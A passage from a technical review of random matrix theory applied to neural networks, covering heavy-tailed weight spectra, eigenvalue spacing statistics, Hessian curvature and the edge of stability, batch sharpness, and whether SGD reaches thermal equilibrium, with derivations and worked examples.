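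*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, February 2026) applied random matrix theory to activations instead of weights. It stacked recent activation vectors into a matrix while a language model was answering a question, and compared the matrix's spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Spectra stayed closer to the law when the model made things up. On three LLaMA models, a small classifier that tracked these spectra gave a made-up answer a higher risk score than a factual one 84% to 89% of the time. This supports using the Marchenko–Pastur law as a baseline for noise, but it is not evidence about whether weight spectra follow power laws.

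### Where the tails could come from

Martin and colleagues name several possible mechanisms, including multiplicative noise in SGD. A simple model shows how it works. Let w be the distance of a weight from its best value. One SGD step gives

new w = (1 − ηh)·w + noise

where h is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. If |1 − ηh| is sometimes larger than one, a run of such batches magnifies w many times over. Suppose that in the steady state |w| exceeds x with probability proportional to x^(−κ). For large x the added noise is negligible, and the probability stays the same after a step only if

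average of |1 − ηh|^κ = 1

With one Gaussian input and a batch size of one, κ is 4 at a learning rate of 0.38 and 2 at 0.67. With a batch size of 10, κ reaches 2 only at a learning rate of 1.67. Smaller batches and larger learning rates therefore both make the tail heavier, and the batch-size effect agrees with the experiment on the small AlexNet.

This mechanism gives heavy tails to the individual weights, however, and trained weight matrices have heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries. A small batch also means more steps per pass through the data, so batch noise may not be the only thing that changed in that experiment. (A later section takes up heavy tails in the gradient noise itself.)

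Large learning rates can also produce heavy tails without batch noise, by changing the weights a lot in a few steps. But in experiments by Wang and colleagues, large SGD steps produced only one outlier, so large steps alone do not guarantee a heavy tail.

The structure of the data is another candidate. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that networks generalize on images because images look statistically alike at every scale. In photographs, the strength of brightness variations at spatial frequency k falls as 1/k^(2−η), where η is a constant. These strengths are the eigenvalues of the covariance between pixels. The number of frequencies below k grows as k² in a flat image, so the number of eigenvalues above λ falls as λ^(−2/(2−η)), which gives

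α = 1 + 2/(2 − η)

This is 2 for η = 0 and 2.1 for η = 0.2. A layer that copied the covariance of its images would have almost exactly the exponent that *SETOL* calls ideal. The agreement is suggestive, but the calculation does not show that a trained layer copies this covariance, and language lacks the two-dimensional geometry of images.

### A network whose spectrum can be calculated

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, solved a case in which the tail comes from the target function. Their network squares the input to each hidden neuron and adds the results, so its output depends on the weights only through S, a multiple of WᵀW. The target has the same form, with a matrix whose i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−γ), for γ above 1/2. The number of eigenvalues above λ then falls as λ^(−1/γ), so

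α = 1 + 1/γ

Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of S, and so sets small eigenvalues to zero. With n examples in d dimensions, the trained network's S has the eigenvalues of

target matrix + δ × (random symmetric matrix)

shifted down by a cutoff, with negative values replaced by zero. Here δ measures the effect of noisy labels and limited data. The random matrix contributes a semicircular bulk of half-width 2δ. Target eigenvalues larger than δ emerge as outliers, by the same mechanism as in the previous section, and the bulk hides the rest.

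With suitable weight decay, and n/d well below d^(2γ), the network learns about (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) features. The test error comes mostly from the features it misses, whose squared eigenvalues add up to about

(n/d)^(−(1 − 1/(2γ))) = (n/d)^(−(3−α)/2)

This links the target's tail exponent to a scaling law. For α = 2, a hundred times as many examples gives ten times as many features and a tenth of the error. For α = 1.5, the error falls by a factor of 32.

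If the weight decay is too weak, the spectrum and the test error change with the amount of data as follows.

| Examples divided by dimension, n/d | Spectrum | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| well below d | small bulk and a growing number of outliers | falls, then rises as the network fits noise |
| about d | large bulk of fitted noise | peaks |
| between d and d^(2γ) | shrinking bulk, with outliers merging into its edge | falls as d²/n |
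| well above d^(2γ) | power-law tail of the target | falls as d²/n |

These phases resemble Martin and Mahoney's, and a heavy tail accompanies low error. But in the last row the target sets the exponent, which stays the same while the error keeps falling as n grows, so the exponent no longer measures the quality of training. The value α = 2 is not special in this model either. Targets with smaller α are easier to learn.

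Defilippis and colleagues trained their networks with an optimizer that uses the full data set, so heavy tails can arise without batch noise. The measured spectra matched the theory for d up to 800. The theory describes only the best possible weights, for Gaussian inputs, and its formulas are rigorous only when n/d grows in proportion to d. For other growth rates, the support comes from simulations.

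### Spacings that still look random

Whatever the shape of a spectrum, one can ask how its neighbouring values are spaced. Take a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b off it. The gap between its eigenvalues is

√((a − c)² + 4b²)

The gap closes only if a − c and b are both zero, which is rare if they are independent random numbers. For Gaussian entries, and gaps s scaled to an average of one, the density is

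P(s) = (πs/2)·exp(−πs²/4)

Wigner proposed this formula, which is also very accurate for large matrices. It gives a gap smaller than 0.1 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 9.5% for values scattered independently. The repulsion also acts over longer distances. In a stretch that holds ten eigenvalues on average, the variance of the count is about 0.9, compared with 10 for independent values.

Thamm and colleagues tested both predictions on trained weight matrices, from small networks for CIFAR-10 up to AlexNet and VGG19. They first rescaled the singular values so that their average density was one everywhere. The gaps between neighbouring singular values agreed with Wigner's formula in every layer tested, and the variance of the number of singular values in a stretch grew only logarithmically with its length, as predicted. However, the density before rescaling no longer followed the Marchenko–Pastur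 law, and the matrices had additional large singular values.

A matrix can have both a heavy-tailed density and random spacings because density is a global property of the spectrum and spacing a local one. The density depends on the variance of the entries and on every correlation among them, but the rescaling removes its effect on the gaps. A little randomness in the entries is enough to make the gaps random. Suppose that a fixed symmetric matrix has N eigenvalues spread over an interval of length one, so that neighbours lie about 1/N apart. Adding independent random entries of size σ/√N mixes the eigenvectors of neighbouring eigenvalues once σ is well above 1/√N, which is 0.03 at N = 1,000. Random entries with σ = 0.1 therefore give Wigner's spacings while barely changing the density.

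For the same reason, the spacings are weak evidence that most singular values carry no information. Thamm and colleagues found better evidence in the singular vectors. A random matrix has singular vectors with Gaussian entries, and in most of the trained layers only the vectors for the largest singular values clearly departed from this. Even that test can miss what a network has learned because, as they point out, a student network that perfectly copied a random teacher would pass every test of randomness.

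Thamm and colleagues pushed one of their CIFAR-10 networks into the lazy regime by multiplying its output by 5, and its second hidden layer still passed all the tests after training. Restoring that layer's initial weights lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something the tests could not detect. The change in the weights was too small to show up in the full matrix. When they subtracted the initial weights, the remainder had a random bulk and a low-rank part that contained the learned information.

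## The curvature of the loss during training

The last two sections described the spectra of the weight matrices. The choice of learning rate depends on a different matrix, the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along its eigenvectors, and the largest is called the sharpness.

Suppose the loss along one eigenvector of the Hessian is ½λx², where λ is the curvature and x is the displacement from the minimum. A gradient step with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x, so for positive λ the error shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. Above that value, x changes sign at every step and grows. All directions share one learning rate, so the direction with the largest curvature limits it. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021)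 illustrates this with a loss whose two curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the two errors by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At η = 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, and after 20 steps the error in the high-curvature direction has grown 38-fold while the other has fallen to a tenth.

### A random-matrix model of the Hessian

For the squared error averaged over n examples, L = (1/2n) Σ (f − y)², differentiating twice gives

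Hessian = (1/n) Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ + (1/n) Σ (f − y) ∇²f

The first sum is the Gauss–Newton part. It has no negative eigenvalues, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the tangent kernel matrix divided by n. The second sum is the residual part, which vanishes if the network fits every example.

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, modelled both parts at critical points, where the gradient is zero. They assumed that the weights and data behave as independent Gaussian numbers. The Gauss–Newton part then has a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, with q equal to the number of weights per example. The residual part has a semicircular spectrum that widens as the square root of the loss. They also assumed that the eigenvectors of the two parts are unrelated. In units where the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues average 1 and the semicircle has half-width 2√(2L),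 the spectrum of the sum follows from a small change to the equation that gave the Marchenko–Pastur law. Let z be a point below all the eigenvalues and g the average of 1/(λ − z). Then

1/g = −z + 1/(1 + qg) − 2Lg

Only the last term is new. As the loss rises, the lowest eigenvalue falls, and it reaches zero at

L_c = [1 − 20q − 8q² + (1 + 8q)^(3/2)] / 16

L_c is 0.125 when q is near zero, 0.044 at q = 0.25 and zero at q = 1. Below L_c, every critical point is a minimum. Just above it, the number of negative eigenvalues grows as (L − L_c)^(3/2). The exponent is 3/2 because the eigenvalue density rises as the square root of the distance from the edge of the spectrum, and the edge moves past zero in proportion to L − L_c. Simulations supported this power law. Pennington and Bahri also found that the minima in a memorization task had a loss close to ½(1 − q)², which they could not explain.

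Modern networks have far more weights than examples, so the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian has many zero eigenvalues, and any nonzero loss makes some of the Hessian's eigenvalues negative. This prediction holds in real networks, but it is a weak test because almost any symmetric residual matrix would also produce negative eigenvalues.

### What measured Hessians look like

Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, measured the Hessian of VGG11, an image network with 28 million weights. The matrix is too large to store, but a series of its products with vectors is enough to estimate the spectrum, and each product takes about as much work as a few gradient computations. Most eigenvalues lay close to zero. A few were still negative after hundreds of passes through the data, and the number of large outliers roughly equaled the number of classes.

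The outliers come from the Gauss–Newton part. For a classifier, this part is an average of outer products of gradients. Each example contributes one gradient for each possible label, weighted by the probability the network gives that label. These gradients cluster by class, and the outliers disappeared when Papyan subtracted the contribution of the class averages.

A rough calculation shows why even a weak class structure can produce a few large eigenvalues. Suppose there are 50,000 examples with one gradient each, and let T be the average squared length of the gradients. If the gradients pointed in unrelated directions, each would contribute an eigenvalue of about T/50,000. Now suppose the average gradient in each of ten classes has a squared length of only 1% of T. Each class average then contributes an eigenvalue of 0.01T/10 = T/1,000, which is 50 times larger than the rest.

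The bulk comes mostly from the residual part, and its shape does not fit the model. For a VGG11 trained on handwritten digits, Papyan found that the density of the residual part falls as a power of |λ|, with an exponent of 2.7 or 2.2 depending on the numerical method, whereas a semicircle has a sharp edge. Papyan also found that the residual part is never negligible, so dropping it would not repair the model. The model therefore misses both the shape of the bulk and the class outliers, which set the learning rate.

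One random-matrix prediction survives. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, computed exact Hessian spectra for networks with up to 20,060 weights and compared neighbouring gaps. The ratio r of two consecutive gaps does not depend on the local density, so it needs no rescaling. For large symmetric random matrices its density is very nearly

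P(r) = 27(r + r²) / [8(1 + r + r²)^(5/2)]

which puts r below 0.1 only 1.5% of the time, compared with 9.1% for independently scattered values. The measured ratios followed this curve for fully connected and convolutional networks, and for a network that predicted bicycle rentals from 13 inputs, although none of the densities was a semicircle. Baskerville and colleagues had to discard eigenvalues that were numerically zero, which made up 29% to 40% of the spectrum in one network.

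The ratios were the same before and after training, so they give no information about what the network has learned. They also describe typical neighbouring eigenvalues, whereas the learning rate depends on the largest one.

### Sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η

The curvature is fixed in the quadratic example, but training a neural network usually increases it. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with tiny steps and saw the sharpness rise from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. They call this progressive sharpening. A learning rate of 0.3 would have been stable at the start of that run, but the limit had fallen to 0.0009 at the peak.

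Practical learning rates are much larger than that, so the sharpness reaches the limit early in training. Cohen and colleagues observed this in a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, trained by full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images with η = 0.01. The sharpness climbed to 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling, with short-lived increases, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and found it at every reasonable learning rate for standard networks on CIFAR-10.

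The level at which the sharpness stops rising depends on the optimizer. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness rose again and stopped at the new limit. With ordinary momentum β, the limit on a quadratic is (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness stopped there instead. So once training is under way, the threshold limits the sharpness more than it limits the learning rate.

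*Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains why training survives. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector, and suppose that the sharpness S depends on another coordinate v, so that the loss contains ½S(v)x². When x swings widely, gradient descent can lower this term by moving v towards smaller S. One step changes S by −½ηS′(v)²x². The rest of the loss meanwhile raises S by ηα per step, where α is the rate of progressive sharpening. With y = S − 2/η and β = S′(v)²,

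new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(α − βx²/2)

If y is positive, x grows until x² exceeds 2α/β. The sharpness then falls below the limit, x shrinks, and the cycle repeats. The argument takes α as given, so it does not explain why networks sharpen.

### Small batches stop the sharpness earlier

Under SGD the sharpness settles below 2/η, and smaller batches give a lower level. One cause is that the curvature differs from batch to batch. Take a single weight x and two training examples with losses ½·100·x² and ½·1,000·x². The full-batch sharpness is 550. If h is the curvature of the current batch, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh, and the average of x² shrinks only if

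(average of h²) / (average of h) < 2/η

The left side grows with the spread of h, so small batches reach the limit at a lower sharpness.

In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) proposed a related quantity for real networks, Batch Sharpness. It is the average of gᵀH_B g divided by the average of |g|², where g is the gradient of a batch and H_B is the Hessian of the same batch. In the one-weight example, it equals the average of h³ divided by the average of h². The table assumes that each batch draws its examples at random, with replacement.

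| Batch size | Full-batch sharpness | Exact limit on 2/η | Sharpness as a share of 2/η at the limit | Batch Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 918 | 60% | 991 |
| 10 | 550 | 587 | 94% | 619 |
| very large | 550 | 550 | 100% | 550 |

Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At every batch size, Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and hovered there, while the full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch at that point made the loss spike, even though the full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new 2/η. The same changes caused no spike when made before Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η.

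These interventions matter because a quantity can sit at 2/η without any instability. If the loss is steady on average, the expected gain and loss of a step cancel:

−η|∇L|² + ½η² × (average of gᵀHg) = 0

where H is the full-batch Hessian. The average of gᵀHg divided by |∇L|² is then 2/η for any steady jitter, including harmless jitter in a flat region. Only the response to a larger step or smaller batch distinguishes jitter from instability.

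Batch Sharpness is still not an exact stability limit, and the experimental evidence for it is stronger than the theory. In the one-weight example with batch size 1, it is 991, above the supposed threshold of 2/η = 950, yet the average of x² falls by 8% per step. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that gradients grow exponentially once Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a constant times η, so their theorem must need some condition that excludes this case.

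Gradient noise may be a second cause. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, added noise of variance σ² to the gradient along the top eigenvector in the self-stabilization equations. The average of x² then changes according to

new average = (1 + ηy)² × old average + η²σ²

A steady sharpness still requires an average x² of 2α/β. Substituting this and keeping the leading terms gives

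y = −ηβσ²/(4α)

Gradient noise keeps the oscillations going, so the sharpness must fall below 2/η for them to settle. Larger learning rates and noisier gradients widen the gap between the sharpness and 2/η, while faster progressive sharpening narrows it. Liao and colleagues report that the predicted gaps agree quantitatively with those measured for three kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

Other measurements fit this formula less well. Noise variance falls as one over the batch size, so the gap should too if α and β stay fixed, but Andreyev and Beneventano found no power law between the gap and batch size. They also added isotropic or diagonal Gaussian noise to full-batch gradient descent, and the sharpness still rose to 2/η. It stopped lower only when the noise came from reweighting the examples, which changes the Hessian as well as the gradient. This favours varying curvature as the main cause,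 but is not decisive because, as Huang and Deng note, SGD noise is strongest in the sharp directions. Isotropic noise of the same total size is weaker there, so the formula would predict a smaller gap for it. Adding noise only along the top eigenvector would be a more direct test.

### What changes with width

The tangent kernel connects these results to the wide-network limits. When a network fits its data, the residual part of the Hessian is zero, and for squared error the sharpness equals the top eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by n. In the lazy regime the kernel barely changes, so there is no progressive sharpening at infinite width. Consistent with this, Cohen and colleagues found that wider networks sharpen less under both the lazy scaling and the standard one. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness can fall late in training as the classifier becomes confident, while the kernel's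 top eigenvalue keeps rising.

The two-layer linear network solved earlier for a single example shows the effect of the parametrization. Its kernel is 2√(1 + γ₀²f²) when the output is f. The comparison below uses a target of 10. The lazy scaling sets γ₀ = 1/√N, and µP sets γ₀ = 0.1 at every width, so the two networks match at width 100. The largest stable learning rate is 2 divided by the final kernel.

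| Width | Final kernel, lazy scaling | Largest stable η, lazy scaling | Final kernel, µP | Largest stable η, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 0.95 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 0.995 | 2.83 | 0.71 |

This calculation ignores the differences between random initial weights. Lauditi and colleagues account for them in deep linear networks, where the outliers of the weight matrices determine the kernel's top eigenvalue. Like the outliers, this eigenvalue grew nearly the same way at every width under µP, but under the lazy scaling its path flattened out in the widest networks. A larger learning rate made the eigenvalue rise faster, until it reached the edge of stability.

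The same eigenvalue predicted the largest stable learning rate. That rate changed little with width under µP, and the theory predicted when a learning rate would fail to transfer between widths. Learning rates therefore transfer in these networks because the curvature develops in the same way at each width. The theory also explains progressive sharpening, which is an assumption in the self-stabilization argument.

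However, linear networks with a few outputs and clean outliers differ greatly from language models. Most language models are trained with Adam, and Andreyev and Beneventano tested neither Adam nor text. It is still unknown whether a width-independent top eigenvalue explains why µP works for large language models.

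## Whether SGD settles into thermal equilibrium

At a fixed learning rate, SGD usually lowers the loss until it levels off, while batch noise keeps the weights moving. Training reaches a steady state when the probability distribution of the weights stops changing. Thermal equilibrium also requires detailed balance, meaning that every transition happens as often as its reverse. Without detailed balance, probability can circulate among weight configurations even though the distribution stays constant. Many analyses of SGD borrow temperature and free energy from equilibrium physics, so it matters whether probability circulates in this way.

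### The SGD equation and its temperature

A batch of S examples gives a gradient with average ∇L and covariance C/S, where C is the covariance of the per-example gradients. Each step therefore moves the weights by −η∇L plus a random displacement with covariance η²C/S. Let one unit of time stand for 1/η steps. The random displacements are independent, so their covariances add up to ηC/S per unit of time. For small η, SGD then approximately follows the stochastic differential equation

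dw = −∇L dt + Gaussian noise with covariance (ηC/S) dt

Half of this covariance, D = ηC/(2S), is the diffusion matrix. The density p of the weights changes at the rate −∇·J, where the current is

J = −p∇L − ∇·(Dp)

In a steady state, J has zero divergence. In equilibrium, J itself is zero everywhere.

Suppose that the noise has the same variance c in every direction and at every point. D is then T times the identity, with

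T = ηc/(2S)

and the current vanishes for p ∝ exp(−L/T). This is the Gibbs distribution, and T is the effective temperature. With η = 0.1, S = 100 and c = 1, T is 0.0005, and doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged. Around a minimum, a direction with curvature h has variance T/h, so its average loss is T/2 whatever the curvature. Huang and Deng note that momentum m multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m), and that the rule T ∝ η/S fails for large batches, where the finite size of the steps matters more than the noise.

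Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, objected that SGD does not turn into this equation in any limit. If η goes to zero at a fixed batch size, so does the noise covariance ηC/S, and only plain gradient descent remains. The equation is therefore at best an approximation for small but finite η. A quadratic loss shows how good it is. The exact variance of SGD along a direction with curvature h is

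T / (h(1 − ηh/2))

so the true temperature exceeds T by 5% at ηh = 0.1. It is twice T at ηh = 1 and 20 times T at ηh = 1.9. In the previous section the sharpest directions settled near ηh = 2, where the factor diverges, so the equation is least reliable exactly there.

### Two weights with a circulating current

Real gradient noise is not uniform, and two weights are enough to show what changes. Let the drift be −Hθ with H = diag(1, 3), so the loss is ½(θ₁² + 3θ₂²), and let D have 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. If Σ is the covariance of the weights, it changes at the rate −HΣ − ΣH + 2D. Setting this to zero gives

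Σᵢⱼ = 2Dᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ)

where h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3. The variances are therefore 1 and 1/3, and the covariance is 2 × 0.5/4 = 1/4.

For a Gaussian density the current is p times a velocity, (DΣ⁻¹ − H)θ. It vanishes only if Σ = H⁻¹D. A covariance matrix must be symmetric, and H⁻¹D is symmetric only if H and D commute. Here they do not, and the velocity is

(−3θ₁ + 12θ₂, −4θ₁ + 3θ₂)/13

This flow carries probability clockwise round the minimum, completing a loop in 13.1 units of time. A single trajectory does not show the loop, because correlations in the weights' positions decay within about one unit, but averages do. The average product of θ₁ now and θ₂ one unit later is e⁻³/4 = 0.012, while that of θ₂ now and θ₁ one unit later is e⁻¹/4 = 0.092. Reversing time would swap these two averages, so the data show the direction of time.

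If D equals H instead, the two matrices commute, Σ is the identity and no current flows. But the variances are then equal, whereas the Gibbs distribution of the loss would have variances in the ratio 3 to 1.

| Diffusion matrix D | Variances of θ₁ and θ₂ | Covariance | Average loss from θ₁ and θ₂ | Current | Gibbs distribution of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 1 and 1/3 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | none | yes, T = 1 |
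| 1 on the diagonal, 0.5 off it | 1 and 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | circulates | no |
| equal to H | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 1.5 | none | no |

Measuring only the loss from each weight would give a single temperature for the system with a current and two different temperatures for the system without one. Equal temperatures and detailed balance are therefore separate properties, and neither implies the other.

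The case D ∝ H is a reasonable first guess for a network near a good fit. With squared error, the gradient on one example is (f − y)∇f. If the remaining errors f − y are independent of ∇f and have variance ε², then C is ε² times the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, which makes up most of the Hessian when the errors are small. This agrees with the earlier remark that SGD noise is strongest in the sharp directions, although Huang and Deng warn that the approximation behind it can be poor in practice.

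Even then, detailed balance can fail when layers have different effective learning rates. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) analyses groups of weights that each have their own effective learning rate. For two single weights with independent noise, coupled through the Hessian of the loss, detailed balance holds only if the product of effective learning rate and noise variance is the same for both. A network whose layers have different weight norms has no obvious reason to meet this condition.

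### Measuring the noise and the loops

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, wrote the steady state as exp(−Φ/T), with T = η/(2S) and a potential Φ that takes the place of the loss. They proved that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is uniform. For the circulating example, with the temperature absorbed into D,

Φ = (8θ₁² − 12θ₁θ₂ + 24θ₂²)/13

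which has a cross term that the loss lacks. Near a critical point they split the gradient of the loss into (D + Q)∇Φ, where Q is antisymmetric. The D part holds the distribution together against diffusion. The Q part pushes the weights along contours of equal Φ, so it drives the current without changing the distribution. In the example, Q has entries −1/4 and 1/4 off the diagonal.

They then measured C in small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, and its nonzero eigenvalues spread over a very wide range. The rank is low partly because a covariance built from n gradients has a rank of at most n, so for a network with a million weights trained on 50,000 images it cannot exceed 5%. The noise is still very far from uniform, which rules out the Gibbs distribution of the loss for these networks.

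Their evidence for loops is weaker. They trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 passes through the data and found slow oscillations in the weights, which stayed correlated over long times. They interpreted this as motion along closed loops. But flat directions also produce long correlations in equilibrium. At learning rate η, the position along a direction with curvature h stays correlated for about 1/(ηh) steps, which is a million steps for their learning rate of 0.001 and h = 0.001. Comparing correlations forwards and backwards in time, as in the two-weight example, would distinguish loops from slow equilibrium motion.

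Itin measures a quantity of that kind, ΔᵀH′Δ − ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the step between two consecutive weight vectors and H and H′ are the Hessians before and after it. Swapping the two states reverses the sign, so the average must be zero if every transition is as frequent as its reverse. Itin found an asymmetry over finite stretches of training in convolutional networks trained with momentum on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is the most direct evidence against detailed balance in trained networks, but it does not identify the cause, since finite steps alone can break detailed balance even when the underlying equation satisfies it. The quantity also cannot detect the current in the two-weight example, because the Hessian there is constant and the difference is always zero.

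### Balance relations that every steady state obeys

Another empirical test, by Yaida, needs no stochastic differential equation. If the distribution of weights is steady, the average of |w|² cannot change. One step turns |w|² into |w|² − 2ηw·g + η²|g|², where g is the batch gradient, so

average of w·∇L = (η/2) × average of |g|²

Yaida tested the relation on a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons trained on MNIST, and on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum. Both used batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1. The running averages of the relation's two sides converged within 100 passes through the data. When training continued at lower learning rates, they converged again, but more slowly. Yaida also used the relation to build a schedule that cuts the learning rate by 10% whenever the two sides agree to within 1%. This schedule matched the accuracy of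 a hand-set one.

Applying the same argument to the loss gives a second relation. Its leading terms are the balance that the previous section used to separate harmless jitter from instability. If the loss is quadratic and the noise is constant, the average squared gradient is then proportional to η. This proportionality held on MNIST for learning rates up to about 0.01 but failed on CIFAR-10 even near 0.001, so the quadratic approximation behind the two-weight example describes the CIFAR-10 network poorly at ordinary learning rates.

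Yaida called the approach to stationarity "equilibration", but the relations do not test for equilibrium. In the continuous-time limit, the first relation requires the average of θ·Hθ to equal the sum of the diagonal entries of D. All three systems in the table satisfy it, with both sides equal to 2, 2 and 4, respectively.

The fluctuation-dissipation theorem of physics is stricter than Yaida's relations, which are named after it. In equilibrium, a system's spontaneous fluctuations determine how it responds to a small push. In the circulating example, a push on θ₁ never moves θ₂, because H has no off-diagonal entries. Yet the two weights fluctuate together, with a correlation of 0.43, which could not happen in equilibrium at a single temperature. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) applies the theorem to SGD on linear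 regression without weight decay. In that setting, the dynamics change from equilibrium to non-equilibrium when the model becomes large enough to fit every training example. Dynamical mean-field theory tracks both correlations and responses, and comparing them gives a definition of temperature that a later section uses.

### SGD as free-energy minimization

Among all distributions of the weights, the Gibbs distribution minimizes the free energy

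F = U − TS

where U is the average loss and S, from here to the end of the ideal-gas discussion, is the entropy of the distribution and not the batch size. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, asked whether real networks behave this way at a temperature that depends only on the learning rate.

They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at each of many learning rates. Normalization made the output independent of the length of the weight vector, and they fixed that length at one. For each run they measured the final loss and estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 snapshots of the weights. The temperature at a learning rate is dU/dS, the slope of loss against entropy across runs at neighbouring learning rates.

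In a network with 8 channels, too small to memorize the training images, loss and entropy rose with the learning rate. The temperature was well defined and also rose steadily, as the hypothesis requires. A network with 64 channels behaved similarly at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy kept falling, and the temperature, calculated here from the changes during a single run, fell towards zero.

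If a network can interpolate its training data, the gradient for each example is zero at the minimum, so the gradient noise is zero there too. The weights can then come to rest even at a positive learning rate. In T = ηc/(2S), c is therefore constant only for networks that cannot interpolate their data.

This test cannot detect a probability current, because Sadrtdinov and colleagues could compare each steady state only with those at other learning rates, whereas the Gibbs distribution minimizes F over all distributions. In the circulating example, multiplying D by k, as a learning rate k times as large would, multiplies every entry of Σ by k, so U = k and the entropy is ln k plus a constant. The measured temperature, dU/dS = k, is then proportional to the learning rate, and among these steady states F is lowest at the one for that learning rate, even though probability circulates in all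 of them. The experiments therefore show only that loss and entropy trade off smoothly, with a slope that grows with the learning rate.

### An ideal gas of scale-invariant weights

Networks with normalization layers usually train with weight decay and without a fixed length. If the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector, its gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so every gradient step makes the vector longer and weight decay shortens it. With weight decay λ, the length r settles where the two effects cancel:

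2ηλr² = η²|g|²

Halving the length doubles the gradient, so the noise contributes |g|² = σ²(d − 1)/r², where d is the number of weights and σ² the noise variance per direction at length one. This gives

r = [ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ)]^(1/4)

The steady-state weight norm is therefore proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), and doubling it takes a 16-fold increase in η/λ. (Under AdamW the corresponding norm grows as the square root of η/λ.)

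Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, noticed that this is the ideal gas law, pV = RT, if

- the pressure p is the weight decay λ,
- the volume V is r²/2,
- the gas constant R is (d − 1)/2,
- the temperature T is ησ²/(2r²), which equals √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))).

Because the weight norm adjusts itself, the temperature depends on √(ηλ) instead of η. Stronger weight decay raises the temperature because it shortens the weight vectors, and shorter vectors turn further with each step.

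They tested the law on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of η and λ. The noise level σ², which the simple theory treats as a constant, varied with the settings, mainly through the product ηλ. Once they inserted the measured σ², the predicted norm closely matched the real one except at large η and λ. There the full-batch gradient, which the formula neglects, lengthens the weights further. Itin derived the exact correction for SGD. The average of r² exceeds the prediction by the factor

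(1 + G)/(1 − ηλ/2)

where G is the mean squared full-batch gradient divided by the noise variance. If G is 0.1 and ηλ is small, the norm is about 5% too long.

They also tested a relation between derivatives of the entropy, known in thermodynamics as a Maxwell relation:

∂S/∂(log η) − ∂S/∂(log λ) = (d − 1)/2

The Maxwell relation held to within about 3%, but this is not evidence of equilibrium. Although the derivation in physics starts from an equilibrium state, Itin showed that the relation follows from scale invariance alone. If η is multiplied by a factor a, λ is divided by a, and the initial weights are multiplied by √a, the decay per step, ηλ, stays the same. The gradient shrinks by √a while the learning rate grows by a, so every step is √a times as long and the whole trajectory is enlarged by √a. Enlarging a distribution on a sphere by √a adds (d − 1)/2 × log a to its entropy, which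 is the Maxwell relation. The relation therefore holds whether or not a probability current flows.

By the same argument, the fourth-root law is exact whenever ηλ stays fixed, because η/λ then grows as a² and the norm as √a. The law can fail only when ηλ changes, which is when σ² varied in the experiments.

### Gaussian or heavy-tailed noise

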